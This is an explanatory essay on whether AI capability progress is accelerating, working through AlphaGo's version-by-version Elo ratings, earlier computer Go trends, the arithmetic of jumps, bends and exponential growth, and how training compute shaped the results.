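# Is progress in AI capabilities accelerating? The evidence from AlphaGo Zero and later milestones

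## What does it mean to say that AI progress is accelerating?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is accelerating if AI systems now gain more capability per year than they used to. Commentators often infer this from a milestone, a dated event in which an AI system first does something notable. One milestone came in October 2017, when Google's AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself the board game Go. It began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself over about three days. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that it then won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

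In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A Go position offers many more possible moves than a chess position, and computers took much longer to master the game. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and searched ahead through the continuations that looked promising. Its first published version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, the next beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and a version called AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. All of these versions learned at first from human games. AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself, a method called self-play. Searching ahead produced better moves than the network's first guesses. The network then learned to predict those better moves and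 the eventual winner, which made the next round of searching stronger.

Press coverage quickly drew conclusions from this result about the pace of the whole field. In *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go*, the computational neuroscientist Geoff Goodhill saw the result as a demonstration of "the feverish rate of progress in modern AI". Slate's *Google's AI Made Some Pretty Huge Leaps This Week* (2017) ended with a prediction that progress would "come even faster now". A reader who signed as Jed posted the Slate article to a mailing list, commented that "Progress in AI seems to be accelerating", and credited the finding to DeepMind's paper in *Nature*. The paper mentions "rapid progress" in its introduction, but it measures the strength of Go programs and does not report that AI progress is accelerating.

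The claim soon reached a much larger audience. In March 2018 Elon Musk told the South by Southwest conference that "the rate of improvement is exponential", citing AlphaGo's victories as an example, according to MedCity News' *Elon Musk*. Inverse's *Elon Musk Answers A.I. Questions at SXSW* reports that he also cited the 100–0 match. Musk said AlphaGo rose from weak player to world champion in "maybe six to nine months", but 19 months separated its win over Fan Hui from its win over Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. Even with the right dates, a list of increasingly strong opponents doesn't give a rate of improvement, because it doesn't measure how much stronger each opponent was than the last.

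### Fast, sudden, faster, and faster still

This coverage conflates four claims: that progress is fast, that there was a jump, that the rate of progress has risen, and that the rate will keep rising.

Progress can be fast without accelerating. Calling it fast compares its rate with something else, such as human learning or what experts expected. DeepMind's own statements were of this kind. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) begins with "rapid progress in a wide variety of domains", and *DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero Becomes Go Champion Without Human Assistance* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, on how far AlphaGo had come "in only two years".

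The rate of progress in AI is how quickly researchers produce better programs, not how quickly a program improves during training. The Next Web's *Google's DeepMind achieves machine learning breakthroughs at a terrifying pace* (2017) said that AlphaGo Zero could beat AlphaGo "only 40 days later", but 40 days was the length of AlphaGo Zero's longer training run. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) correctly put the time between the Lee Sedol match and the announcement of AlphaGo Zero at 19 months.

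A jump is a one-off gain in capability, after which progress may return to its earlier rate. Quanta Magazine reported that expert observers found the 100–0 result stunning. Their surprise is some evidence of a jump, at least relative to what they expected, but it isn't evidence of how fast AI improved over the following year.

Strictly, acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress, which is what Jed asserted. Showing it requires comparing two rates, which takes at least three dated measurements on one scale, or more if the measurements are noisy. Slate's closing line went further, forecasting that self-teaching programs, combined with AutoML, a Google project in which software designs other machine-learning software, "could seriously speed up" DeepMind's discoveries. This is a hypothesis about a cause of acceleration, and it could be right or wrong whether or not progress had already been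 accelerating.

### Level, rate and change of rate

Let y(t) be the level of capability that the best system has reached at time t, on some numerical scale. The average rate of progress between two dates is the gain in level divided by the time it took:

rate = (y(t₂) − y(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁)

The rate of progress on a smooth curve is its slope, dy/dt. Progress accelerates when the slope increases, meaning d²y/dt² is positive. The table shows three imaginary systems whose levels all rise by 10 points a year at first, with each year's gain in brackets.

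| Year | Steady line | Line with a jump | Line that bends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 (+10) | 110 (+10) | 110 (+10) |
| 2 | 120 (+10) | 120 (+10) | 120 (+10) |
| 3 | 130 (+10) | 150 (+30) | 150 (+30) |
| 4 | 140 (+10) | 160 (+10) | 180 (+30) |
| 5 | 150 (+10) | 170 (+10) | 210 (+30) |

Up to year 3, the jump and the bend are identical. Anyone who stops measuring there sees a gain three times the usual size and cannot tell whether it will repeat. Observers were in this position in October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero was the newest point in its series.

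The research group AI Impacts faced the same problem when it searched the history of technology for sudden advances. The working rule in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* is to count a new, faster trend only after two surprising data points in a row. The group measures the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now stands at 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is worth 95 years. By the same arithmetic, the jump in the table is worth two years, far short of the ten AI Impacts requires to record one.

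A jump and a bend can also happen together. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough. In 1987 a new compound raised the record temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. The airspeed record followed a similar pattern. In 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised it by 19 years' worth of earlier progress, and the average annual gain then increased from 16 to 129 miles per hour.

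In a September 2017 essay, a few weeks before the AlphaGo Zero announcement, the roboticist Rodney Brooks granted that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) had brought a sudden gain in performance. But he called it "an isolated event" that had been thirty years in the making. He thought more such events might come, but that no law determined how often. Brooks had no series of measurements for AI to support this view, so it remains a rival interpretation of the same history, which Slate's and Musk's remarks did not rule out.

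Writers on AI risk often use the word "discontinuity", which can hide the difference between a jump in the progress curve and a bend in it. The forum post *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"* separates the curve's shape from its steepness, and both from the amount of calendar time involved, but it still groups "a sharp jump or change" in the curve together. The difference matters to a forecaster because, by year 10, the line with a jump in the table would stand at 220 and the line that bends at 360.

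### Elo ratings

For games such as chess and Go there is a standard scale of playing strength, the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the result when the players meet. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Take a difference of 200 points. Then 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should collect 76% of the points. Equal players get 50% each. A lead of 400 points gives 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%.

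The formula uses only the differences between players' ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change its predictions, so a rating has meaning only within the pool of players it came from.

The formula also shows that the headline score of 100–0 sets a minimum for the gap between the two programs but no maximum. A player with a lead of 500 points would win 100 games in a row less than 1% of the time, so a gap that small is unlikely. With a lead of 800 points the chance is about 37%, and with 1,200 it is about 90%. Any larger lead would produce practically the same result. To place the versions on a scale, Silver and colleagues ran a tournament that included AlphaGo Master and several older, weaker Go programs.

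### Exponential growth on two scales

Musk's word "exponential" means growth by a constant percentage. If a quantity starts at y₀ and grows by a fraction g every year, then after t years

y = y₀ × (1 + g)^t

and taking logarithms gives

log y = log y₀ + t × log(1 + g)

The right-hand side of the last line is a constant plus t times another constant, so exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios (1 to 2 is as far as 50 to 100). On an ordinary axis it curves upwards, because each year's percentage applies to a larger base. Whether exponential growth counts as acceleration therefore depends on the axis. The yearly gain keeps rising in absolute units but is constant as a percentage. Acceleration in percentage terms would mean that the percentage itself rises, or equivalently that the doubling time gets shorter. This is a stricter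 standard, because any growing quantity that meets it also accelerates in absolute units, but the reverse is often false.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist, showed in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, that the same progress can always be described as either linear or exponential, depending on the scale. The Elo rating of the best chess programs had risen almost linearly for more than 30 years, by about 50 points a year. Felten then defined a second rating, "ExpElo", as the exponential of Elo. The ratio of two ExpElo ratings gives exactly the same predictions as the difference between the corresponding Elo ratings, but on the ExpElo scale the same chess programs improved exponentially. An Elo lead of d points corresponds to odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, so a steady gain of 50 points a year multiplies a program's odds against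 a fixed opponent by 10^(0.125), or about 1.33, every year. Felten thought Elo the more natural measure for chess, but it is much harder to say whether AI capability in general has a natural measure.

Exponential growth can be slow. In the preceding post of the series, Felten gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. A deposit of $1,000 earns $10 in the first year and $10.10 in the second. The balance grows exponentially, and its growth in dollars accelerates, but it takes about 70 years to double.

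### Why forecasts depend on the answer

People who forecast future AI systems usually take a measured rate and extend it. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Across models released from 2019 to 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months. Extending that trend, METR expected AI that could complete month-long software tasks (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2030, with 80% confidence. Extending only the steeper trend of 2024 and 2025 brought the date forward to early 2027. The two forecasts used overlapping measurements, and most of the difference arose because the second was based on a faster rate of progress.

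The dates differ so widely because going from a horizon of one hour to one of 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings, which is 52 months at seven months per doubling and 30 months at four. After one year, the curve that doubles every four months is 2.4 times as high as the curve that doubles every seven, and after three years it is more than 14 times as high. If the faster curve is correct, someone planning safety research or regulation around the slower one would have far less time than expected. Someone who mistook a one-time jump for a lasting increase in the growth rate would prepare too early for systems that were still years away.

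Even a correctly measured rate of progress can stop applying. Felten expected the long rise in chess ratings to level off within a few years, because one estimate put perfect play at a rating of about 3,600 and the best programs were already at 3,400 or 3,500. Growth can also stop because people don't need more. Brooks showed sponsors of the laboratory he ran at MIT that the storage in an iPod costing about $400 had doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more years of doubling would have meant about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. But 160 gigabytes was already enough for almost anyone's music collection, and the top iPod on sale in 2017 had 128.

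## Did the AlphaGo versions improve at an increasing rate?

The ratings and dates that DeepMind published suggest that the AlphaGo versions did not improve at an increasing rate. AlphaGo gained about 1,400 Elo points a year from October 2015 to January 2017, and about 440 a year from then until the announcement of AlphaGo Zero. But even the slower rate was probably above the pace of computer Go in the years before AlphaGo, so progress did speed up when it arrived. The answer depends on where the series starts and on which date one uses for the last version.

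### What changed from version to version

DeepMind named the first two versions after the professionals they beat. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo Fan's two neural networks: a policy network, which proposed moves, and a value network, which estimated who would win.

DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict human moves, using nearly 30 million positions from games on KGS, an online Go server. The network predicted the next move with 57% accuracy, compared with 44% for the best result from other research groups. It then played against earlier versions of itself, and its weights were adjusted to make it win more often. After this training, it beat the version trained only on human moves in more than 80% of games. DeepMind trained the value network last. When trained on complete human games,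 it memorised their results and evaluated new positions poorly, so the researchers instead used one position from each of 30 million self-play games.

During a game, AlphaGo Fan used Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by simulating many continuations, with more of them devoted to moves that have turned out well so far. It evaluated each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the outcome of a rollout, a very fast game in which a much simpler program chose the moves for both sides until the end. The networks also received human-designed features, such as whether a "ladder", a sequence of captures that can run across the board, would succeed.

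AlphaGo Lee was similar, but its networks were larger, and its value network learned from games that the full program, including search, played against itself. AlphaGo Master was a bigger redesign. According to the 2017 paper by Silver and colleagues, Master already used a single network, like AlphaGo Zero's, to both propose moves and judge positions, and it had Zero's search method and training algorithm. But Master still started its training from human games and used rollouts and handcrafted features, all of which Zero dropped.

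So learning without human games, which drew most of the attention in October 2017, separates Zero from Master, the version closest to it in strength. Much of the earlier gain, from AlphaGo Lee to Master, seems to have come from the design of the network. DeepMind trained four networks on the same set of self-play games and compared the programs that used them. Replacing the older type of network with a residual network, in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers, added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Together these gains are close to the 1,119 points between Lee and Master, though the experiment used Zero's search and Zero's games, so the agreement may be partly luck.

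### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position s and produces two outputs. The first, p, gives a probability for each of 362 possible moves (361 points on the board, plus a pass). The second, v, is a number between −1, a certain loss for the player to move, and +1, a certain win. Training starts with random weights and then repeats the following steps:

1. In each position of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows the moves with the highest Q + U until it reaches a new position. Q is the average value of the positions found so far after that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N counts the earlier visits to it, so the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate. The network evaluates the new position, and the program updates Q and N along the path.
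2. The program turns the visit counts into search probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a game it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the most visited move, apart from a little random noise in the search.
3. When the game ends, the program stores each position with its π and with the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
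4. The network trains on positions from the latest 500,000 games.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the generation of games.

In step 4, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If the network gave v = 0.4 and the player won, the term is 0.6², or 0.36. The second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those of the search. If the search divides its visits 80:20 between two moves and the network gives them probabilities of 50:50, the term is 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the network also gives 80:20. The last term, with c set to 0.0001, penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training games.

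Searching ahead still made a large difference at the end of training. Without it, the final network had a rating of 3,055, against 5,185 for the full program.

DeepMind ran this loop twice from scratch, and accounts of AlphaGo Zero often mix up the two runs.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Length | about 3 days | about 40 days |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Residual blocks in the network | 20 | 40 |
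| Match result | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

The rating of 5,185 belongs to the second run, so three days of training did not produce the strongest version.

### Elo points per year

Silver and colleagues rated the four versions in a tournament in which every program had five seconds per move. The table lists each rating with the date of that version's best-known match or, for Zero, its announcement.

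| Version | Date | Elo rating | Gain | Months | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | | | |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 5 | 1,430 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 10 | 1,340 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 9 | 440 |

The first two rates are practically equal, at about 1,390 and 1,360 when counted in days instead of whole months. The third is about a third as high. On these figures, AlphaGo's progress was steady and then slowed down with the version that prompted the talk of acceleration.

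The dates can be challenged because the first three are when a version played and the last is when DeepMind published a paper. Dating AlphaGo Fan by publication too would move it to late January 2016, six weeks before the Lee Sedol match. The first rate would then rise to more than 5,000 points a year, making the slowdown much steeper. Dating Master by its win over Ke Jie in May 2017 gives rates of 1,430, 960 and 780 points a year, which is still a decline.

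Training dates would be better than either, since a program has its full strength from the day its training ends, but the 2017 paper gives only the length of the runs. AlphaGo Fan's paper came out about three and a half months after the match. If the gap was the same for Zero, it was ready around the start of July 2017, and the third rate is about 670. The third rate would match the second, 1,340, if Zero was ready around the start of April, and would exceed it if Zero was ready earlier. Such dates are possible, because Master already used the same algorithm and Zero's run took only 40 days. But Master must also have been ready some time before it played, and moving its date back raises the second rate and lowers the third. So with training dates the slowdown could shrink or even disappear, but there would be a clear acceleration only if Zero was ready within a few weeks after Master.

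Programs from one family tend to share weaknesses, and a program may beat its relatives more heavily than it would beat an unrelated opponent of the same strength. Silver and colleagues call this "self-play bias", which they say would make AlphaGo's ratings unrealistically high. To counter it, they included the results of its matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation. Those games link the ratings of AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee to those of human players, but the ratings of Master and Zero are based on games between programs.

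This bias probably doesn't hide an acceleration. The last gain is the best supported number in the table, because Master won some of its games against AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero's score of 89% corresponds to a lead of 363 points, close to the 327 in the ratings. The gain of 1,119 points from Lee to Master is much less certain. A player with that lead loses only about one game in 600, so a few unusual results can change the estimate a lot. But the gain would have to be overstated by about 750 points for the second rate to be as low as the third.

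### Computer Go before AlphaGo

A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go a single stone is worth little, as IEEE Spectrum (2014) explained, and evaluating a position depends on judging which stones will survive a long game. Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers first applied to Go in 2006, avoided that judgment by playing out large numbers of partly random games from a position and counting the wins. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Human vs. Computer Go*, credit it with a significant improvement in playing strength.

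Most records of Go programs' strength before AlphaGo are in ranks and handicaps. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu, for beginners, up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. A difference of one rank corresponds to roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places on the board before the game begins.

Katja Grace collected several of these records in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) and found that programs had improved by about one stone a year. One of her sources was the Ing challenge, which ran until 2000 and gave the year's best program a handicap against strong teenagers. The handicap that programs needed fell by slightly less than one stone a year, but unevenly. It dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't change in three others. From 2009 to 2013, a version of the program Zen that played on KGS gained close to one dan a year. The 2016 paper by Silver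 and colleagues equates one amateur dan on KGS with about 230 Elo points, so the old rate was roughly 230 points a year.

Progress in computer Go had slowed shortly before AlphaGo. In the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (March 2012), one Go player remarked that even a two-year wait for further progress would be a major slowdown. In 2015 the two strongest commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, were still at 6 dan. Lee and colleagues describe the same plateau in games against top professionals. From 2012 to 2015 the best programs could win with a four-stone handicap, but Zen still lost with three.

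Neural networks were already ending the plateau before AlphaGo became public. In December 2014 two teams, one of them at DeepMind, published networks that predicted expert moves much better than earlier methods. DeepMind's network beat the older program GNU Go in 97% of games, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) describes rapid progress over the next year or so. Facebook's darkforest climbed two or three ranks in a few months and reached 5 dan, and in January 2016 an experimental version of Zen, reportedly with neural networks added, briefly reached 7 dan.

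These records are too rough to yield a precise rate. Lee and colleagues report that the handicap in matches between humans and computers was 29 stones in 1998. A fall from 29 stones to four by 2012 averages 1.8 stones a year, almost double Grace's figure, but the matches had different opponents and conditions. The notes to computer-go.info's chart of such matches, *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, list further weaknesses. The human players' ranks come from several rating systems that differ considerably. The hardware ranged from two-core laptops at an event in November 2014 to AlphaGo's 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips a year later.

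Over the longer run, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level, which they had passed by 1987, to superhuman play in 2017. The paper chooses 2017 because that October's version of AlphaGo won 89% of its games against the May version, which had beaten Ke Jie in a three-game match. That match did not prove that the May version was better than Ke Jie, but the October version would have been better than him even if the May version could win only slightly more than 11% of games against him.

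By comparison, AlphaGo went from beating a professional of the second rank to beating Lee Sedol in five months. The 30 years cover some 35 amateur ranks and the professional ranks above them, while the five months cover a small range at the top, so we can't tell whether progress accelerated without measuring both gains on the same scale.

### Did AlphaGo jump above the trend or bend it?

AlphaGo brought both a jump in strength and faster progress, though the evidence for the jump is better. In DeepMind's 2015 tournament, AlphaGo Fan had a rating of 3,140 and Crazy Stone, the next best program, had 1,929. At the earlier rate of 230 points a year, the gap of 1,211 points equals a little over five years of progress. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, called the advance a "large, sudden jump in strength". But it is only about half of the ten years that AI Impacts requires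 to record a discontinuity, and part of it came from AlphaGo's use of much more hardware. On a single machine, AlphaGo's lead was 961 points, or about four years of progress. Handicap games suggest a similar gap, since AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four stones and still won 77% of the time.

AlphaGo's later versions kept improving faster than the old rate, which a one-time jump would not explain. AlphaGo Lee gained 2.6 years' worth of earlier progress in five months, and Master gained almost five years' worth in ten months. Under AI Impacts' working rule, these two surprising data points in a row are enough to count as a new, faster trend. Zero's improvement over Master was also faster than the old rate, at 1.4 years' worth in nine months, but it would hardly stand out if the old rate was really 1.8 stones a year.

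Other Go programs were also improving. In July 2016, a Go player who posts as Uberdude reported in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* that Zen had become the first commercial program to beat a professional with a two-stone handicap. The opponent was not one of the top professionals in Lee and colleagues' comparison, so Zen had not necessarily halved its handicap. But the result fits the idea that neural networks made Go programs in general improve faster.

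The size of the change depends on the baseline. Any steady improvement looks like a dramatic acceleration when compared with the plateau of 2012 to 2015, but part of AlphaGo's gain only returned Go programs to the longer trend. The conversion from ranks to Elo is also doubtful at AlphaGo's level, because the figure of 230 points comes from amateur ranks, which AlphaGo soon far surpassed. The faster trend consists of four versions from one laboratory over two years, and the last gain was the smallest. From these results, we can't tell whether a lasting faster trend had begun or Go programs were rapidly catching up with what neural networks made possible.

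### What the failed forecasts show

Many people took the win over Fan Hui as a sign of acceleration because they had not expected it so soon. According to the 2016 paper, people had thought such a result was at least a decade away. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that a win without a handicap might take another ten years, though he added that he did not like to make predictions.

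Progress can beat a forecast without accelerating, because the forecaster may have underestimated the previous rate. In DeepMind's 2015 ratings, Crazy Stone was 979 points weaker than Fan Hui. Someone who expected programs to take ten years to close that gap was in effect predicting a gain of 98 points a year. At their previous rate of 230 points a year, programs would have closed it in a little over four years.

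Other forecasters were much closer. In 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved a form of two-player poker, how long it would take to build a superhuman Go program. Bowling said five years at most. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years. Brundage counts this as one year off. AlphaGo didn't beat Lee Sedol until 2016, so the best Go program was slightly behind the 2011 trend.

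Yamashita's forecast came close partly by luck, because the plateau and the later burst roughly cancelled out. Brundage thinks that anyone repeating the forecast in 2015 would have had to allow for the slowdown, but doubts that they would have predicted a wait of ten years or more. By that standard, AlphaGo may have arrived a few years early, which is some evidence for a jump. Coulom's guess is weaker evidence, because it was not based on a measured rate, and Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts' expectations.

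### Go programs after 2017

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used a more general form of AlphaGo Zero's method and also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver (2018) compared AlphaZero's Go rating with those of AlphaGo Lee and the 3-day version of AlphaGo Zero, at one second per move. The comparison leaves out the stronger 40-day version, so it doesn't add a fifth point to the series.

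MuZero followed in 2019 and matched AlphaZero's strength in Go. Its search did not have the rules of the game, so the program had to learn how moves change a position. Matching AlphaZero without the rules was a notable advance, but it does not show up in ratings, which measure only playing strength.

Since then, the main public progress has come from KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019 and that volunteers have continued to train on their own computers. Its ratings come from games among its own networks. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so KataGo can't play against it, and nobody can say how many points a year the best Go programs have gained on DeepMind's scale since October 2017.

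## How much of AlphaGo's gain came from more computing power and effort?

Extra hardware explains much of the first AlphaGo's lead over older Go programs, while better methods probably explain most of the gain from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master. The other gains are hard to divide between hardware and methods because DeepMind published too little about the resources used to train each version.

The division matters because a laboratory can speed up its results by spending more. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power adds 500 Elo points to a program, and that computing power becomes ten times cheaper every ten years. A laboratory with a fixed budget then gains 50 points a year. If it starts multiplying its budget by ten every year, it gains 550 points a year without any new ideas. Once the budget levels off, the rate falls back to 50.

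### Hardware, data and effort behind the first AlphaGo

Just before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage argued that people should adjust for hardware, data and effort before treating AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui as progress in AI methods. The hardware adjustment relies on an experiment from the 2016 AlphaGo paper, in which DeepMind ran the same program on different numbers of chips, always with two seconds per move. AlphaGo's neural networks ran on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel, so more GPUs let it examine more positions in that time. With 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and one GPU, AlphaGo had a rating of about 2,200. With 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, its rating was well over 3,000, which means the extra hardware alone took it from amateur to professional strength.

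Most of this gain came from the first few GPUs. A single machine with eight GPUs reached 2,890, almost 700 points more than with one. The version that beat Fan Hui had 176 GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs as the single machine, but was only 250 points stronger.

Rival programs ran on much less computing power than AlphaGo. Crazy Stone used no GPUs and slightly fewer CPUs than AlphaGo's smallest configuration, and its deficit shrinks from 1,211 points to about 270 when compared with that configuration. Brundage thought the newest version of Zen might have been stronger than AlphaGo with one GPU. Facebook's darkforest, which used up to 64 GPUs but only eight CPUs, would have been the best comparison, but it went offline after AlphaGo's win.

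The 270-point figure probably understates what DeepMind's methods contributed. More GPUs would not have made Crazy Stone stronger, so AlphaGo's ability to use them to play better was itself an advance. Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster the size of AlphaGo's, which would have shown how much the older methods could gain from hardware.

Hardware also affects how large a jump looks. Brundage guessed that the same algorithms could not have produced a superhuman program ten or twenty years earlier. If DeepMind had started that much later, it might have gone from amateur to superhuman strength in one step. So the size of the jump depends partly on when someone made a serious attempt.

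Brundage suspected that AlphaGo's large collection of human games explained part of its strength. AlphaGo Zero used no human games but had to generate millions of its own, so computing power replaced human data.

AlphaGo's team had 15 to 20 people, while the Go program darkforest had one or two. According to Brundage, game AI experts who met about a year before AlphaGo's win generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. Brundage therefore proposed tracking two trends separately, one for small teams with modest hardware and one for large teams with huge clusters. AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the first trend. It's unclear whether it was ahead of the second, because there was no earlier Go program to compare it with.

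Brundage also extended the relationship between GPUs and Elo in the scaling experiment to about five minutes of thinking per move. This gave a forecast rating of around 3,500, roughly Lee Sedol's level, without any improvement in the program. It assumed that returns to hardware would stay about the same, although they had already fallen sharply beyond eight GPUs. Brundage's forecast that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning was right, but the win doesn't confirm the assumption about hardware, because DeepMind had also improved the networks.

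### Playing hardware and training compute

DeepMind's 2017 paper reports that AlphaGo Lee played on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero each played on four. AlphaGo Zero therefore used a twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee to choose its moves in matches. This comparison leaves out training compute, the total number of operations used to train a program, which was very large for AlphaGo Zero.

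In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) describe Facebook's attempt to reproduce DeepMind's results. They note that DeepMind used 64 GPUs to update AlphaGo Zero's network but never published how many machines played its training games. They suspect those games were the largest expense. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to play the training games for its next program, AlphaZero.

The longer AlphaGo Zero run also took about 12 times as much compute as the shorter one. Both used 1,600 simulations per move, according to slides by Zitnick, Gong and colleagues on the same Facebook project, but the longer run had about six times as many games and a network with twice as many layers.

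Faster playing hardware can't explain Master's strength, because Master ran on a twelfth of the hardware AlphaGo Lee used. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the search per move added about 200 Elo points to their program. AlphaGo gained about 55 points per doubling of hardware beyond eight GPUs. At these rates, cutting the hardware to a twelfth would lower a program's rating by 200 to 700 points. Master's 1,119-point lead over AlphaGo Lee would therefore probably have been larger on equal hardware.

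### The trend from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, increasing more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. AlexNet, an image-recognition program, was trained on two GPUs in less than a week.

The increase came mainly from spending. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better chips helped, but mostly researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated that the price of computing power was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. At that rate, cheaper computing explains a factor of between 3 and 20 over the whole period, which leaves a factor of at least 15,000 to be explained by higher spending.

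Carey then estimated how long this growth could continue. AlphaGo Zero had probably cost about $10 million, and the cost of the largest experiment was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that pace, it would take 3.7 to 4.6 years to reach $20 billion, about what the biggest technology companies were spending on research and development each year. A government willing to spend $200 billion could continue for five or six years. Carey put the outer limit at ten years, allowing for much cheaper specialised chips.

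The trend broke well before these limits. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the increase would have been about 500-fold.

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable systems and fitted trends to different groups of them:

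| Systems | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All | September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months |
| All | December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months |
| Unusually large | September 2015 to December 2017 | 3.0 months |
| Unusually large | December 2017 to February 2022 | 8.7 months |
| Record-setting, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2016 to 2022 | 8.5 months |
| Record-setting, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2016 to 2022 | 7.5 months |

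AlphaGo Zero makes growth look faster when it falls at the end of a series, and makes later growth look slower when it falls near the start. In the last two rows, leaving out AlphaGo Master and Zero changes the doubling time by only a month, but raises the share of the variation that the trend line explains from 66% to 93%. With the two programs included, the data are compatible with doubling times from about 2 to 19 months. The paper's text gives a one-year doubling time for this trend, but its table gives 8.5 months.

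Other systems also contributed to OpenAI's steep trend. OpenAI put the training compute for AlexNet at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day) and for Google's translation system of September 2016 at 79, a 14,000-fold increase in four years, or a doubling about every 3.5 months. The translation figure is rough, but it suggests that compute was already growing at about this pace before AlphaGo Zero. Leaving out AlphaGo Zero mainly weakens the evidence that this pace continued through 2017.

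Sevilla and colleagues favor an interpretation with two separate trends. They think AlphaGo started a new class of very large projects in late 2015, when companies began to pay for training runs far above the existing compute trend, while compute for ordinary systems kept doubling every five to six months. Two trends fit the later data better than a single line. But they first picked the large systems by eye and then chose a numerical threshold to match, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

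### What the same strength cost later

One way to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute is to measure how much compute later programs need to reach the same strength. Facebook's ELF OpenGo used 2,000 GPUs and became superhuman after nine days of training. The full training run took about 16 days and 20 million games. An early version won all 20 of its games against four top professionals.

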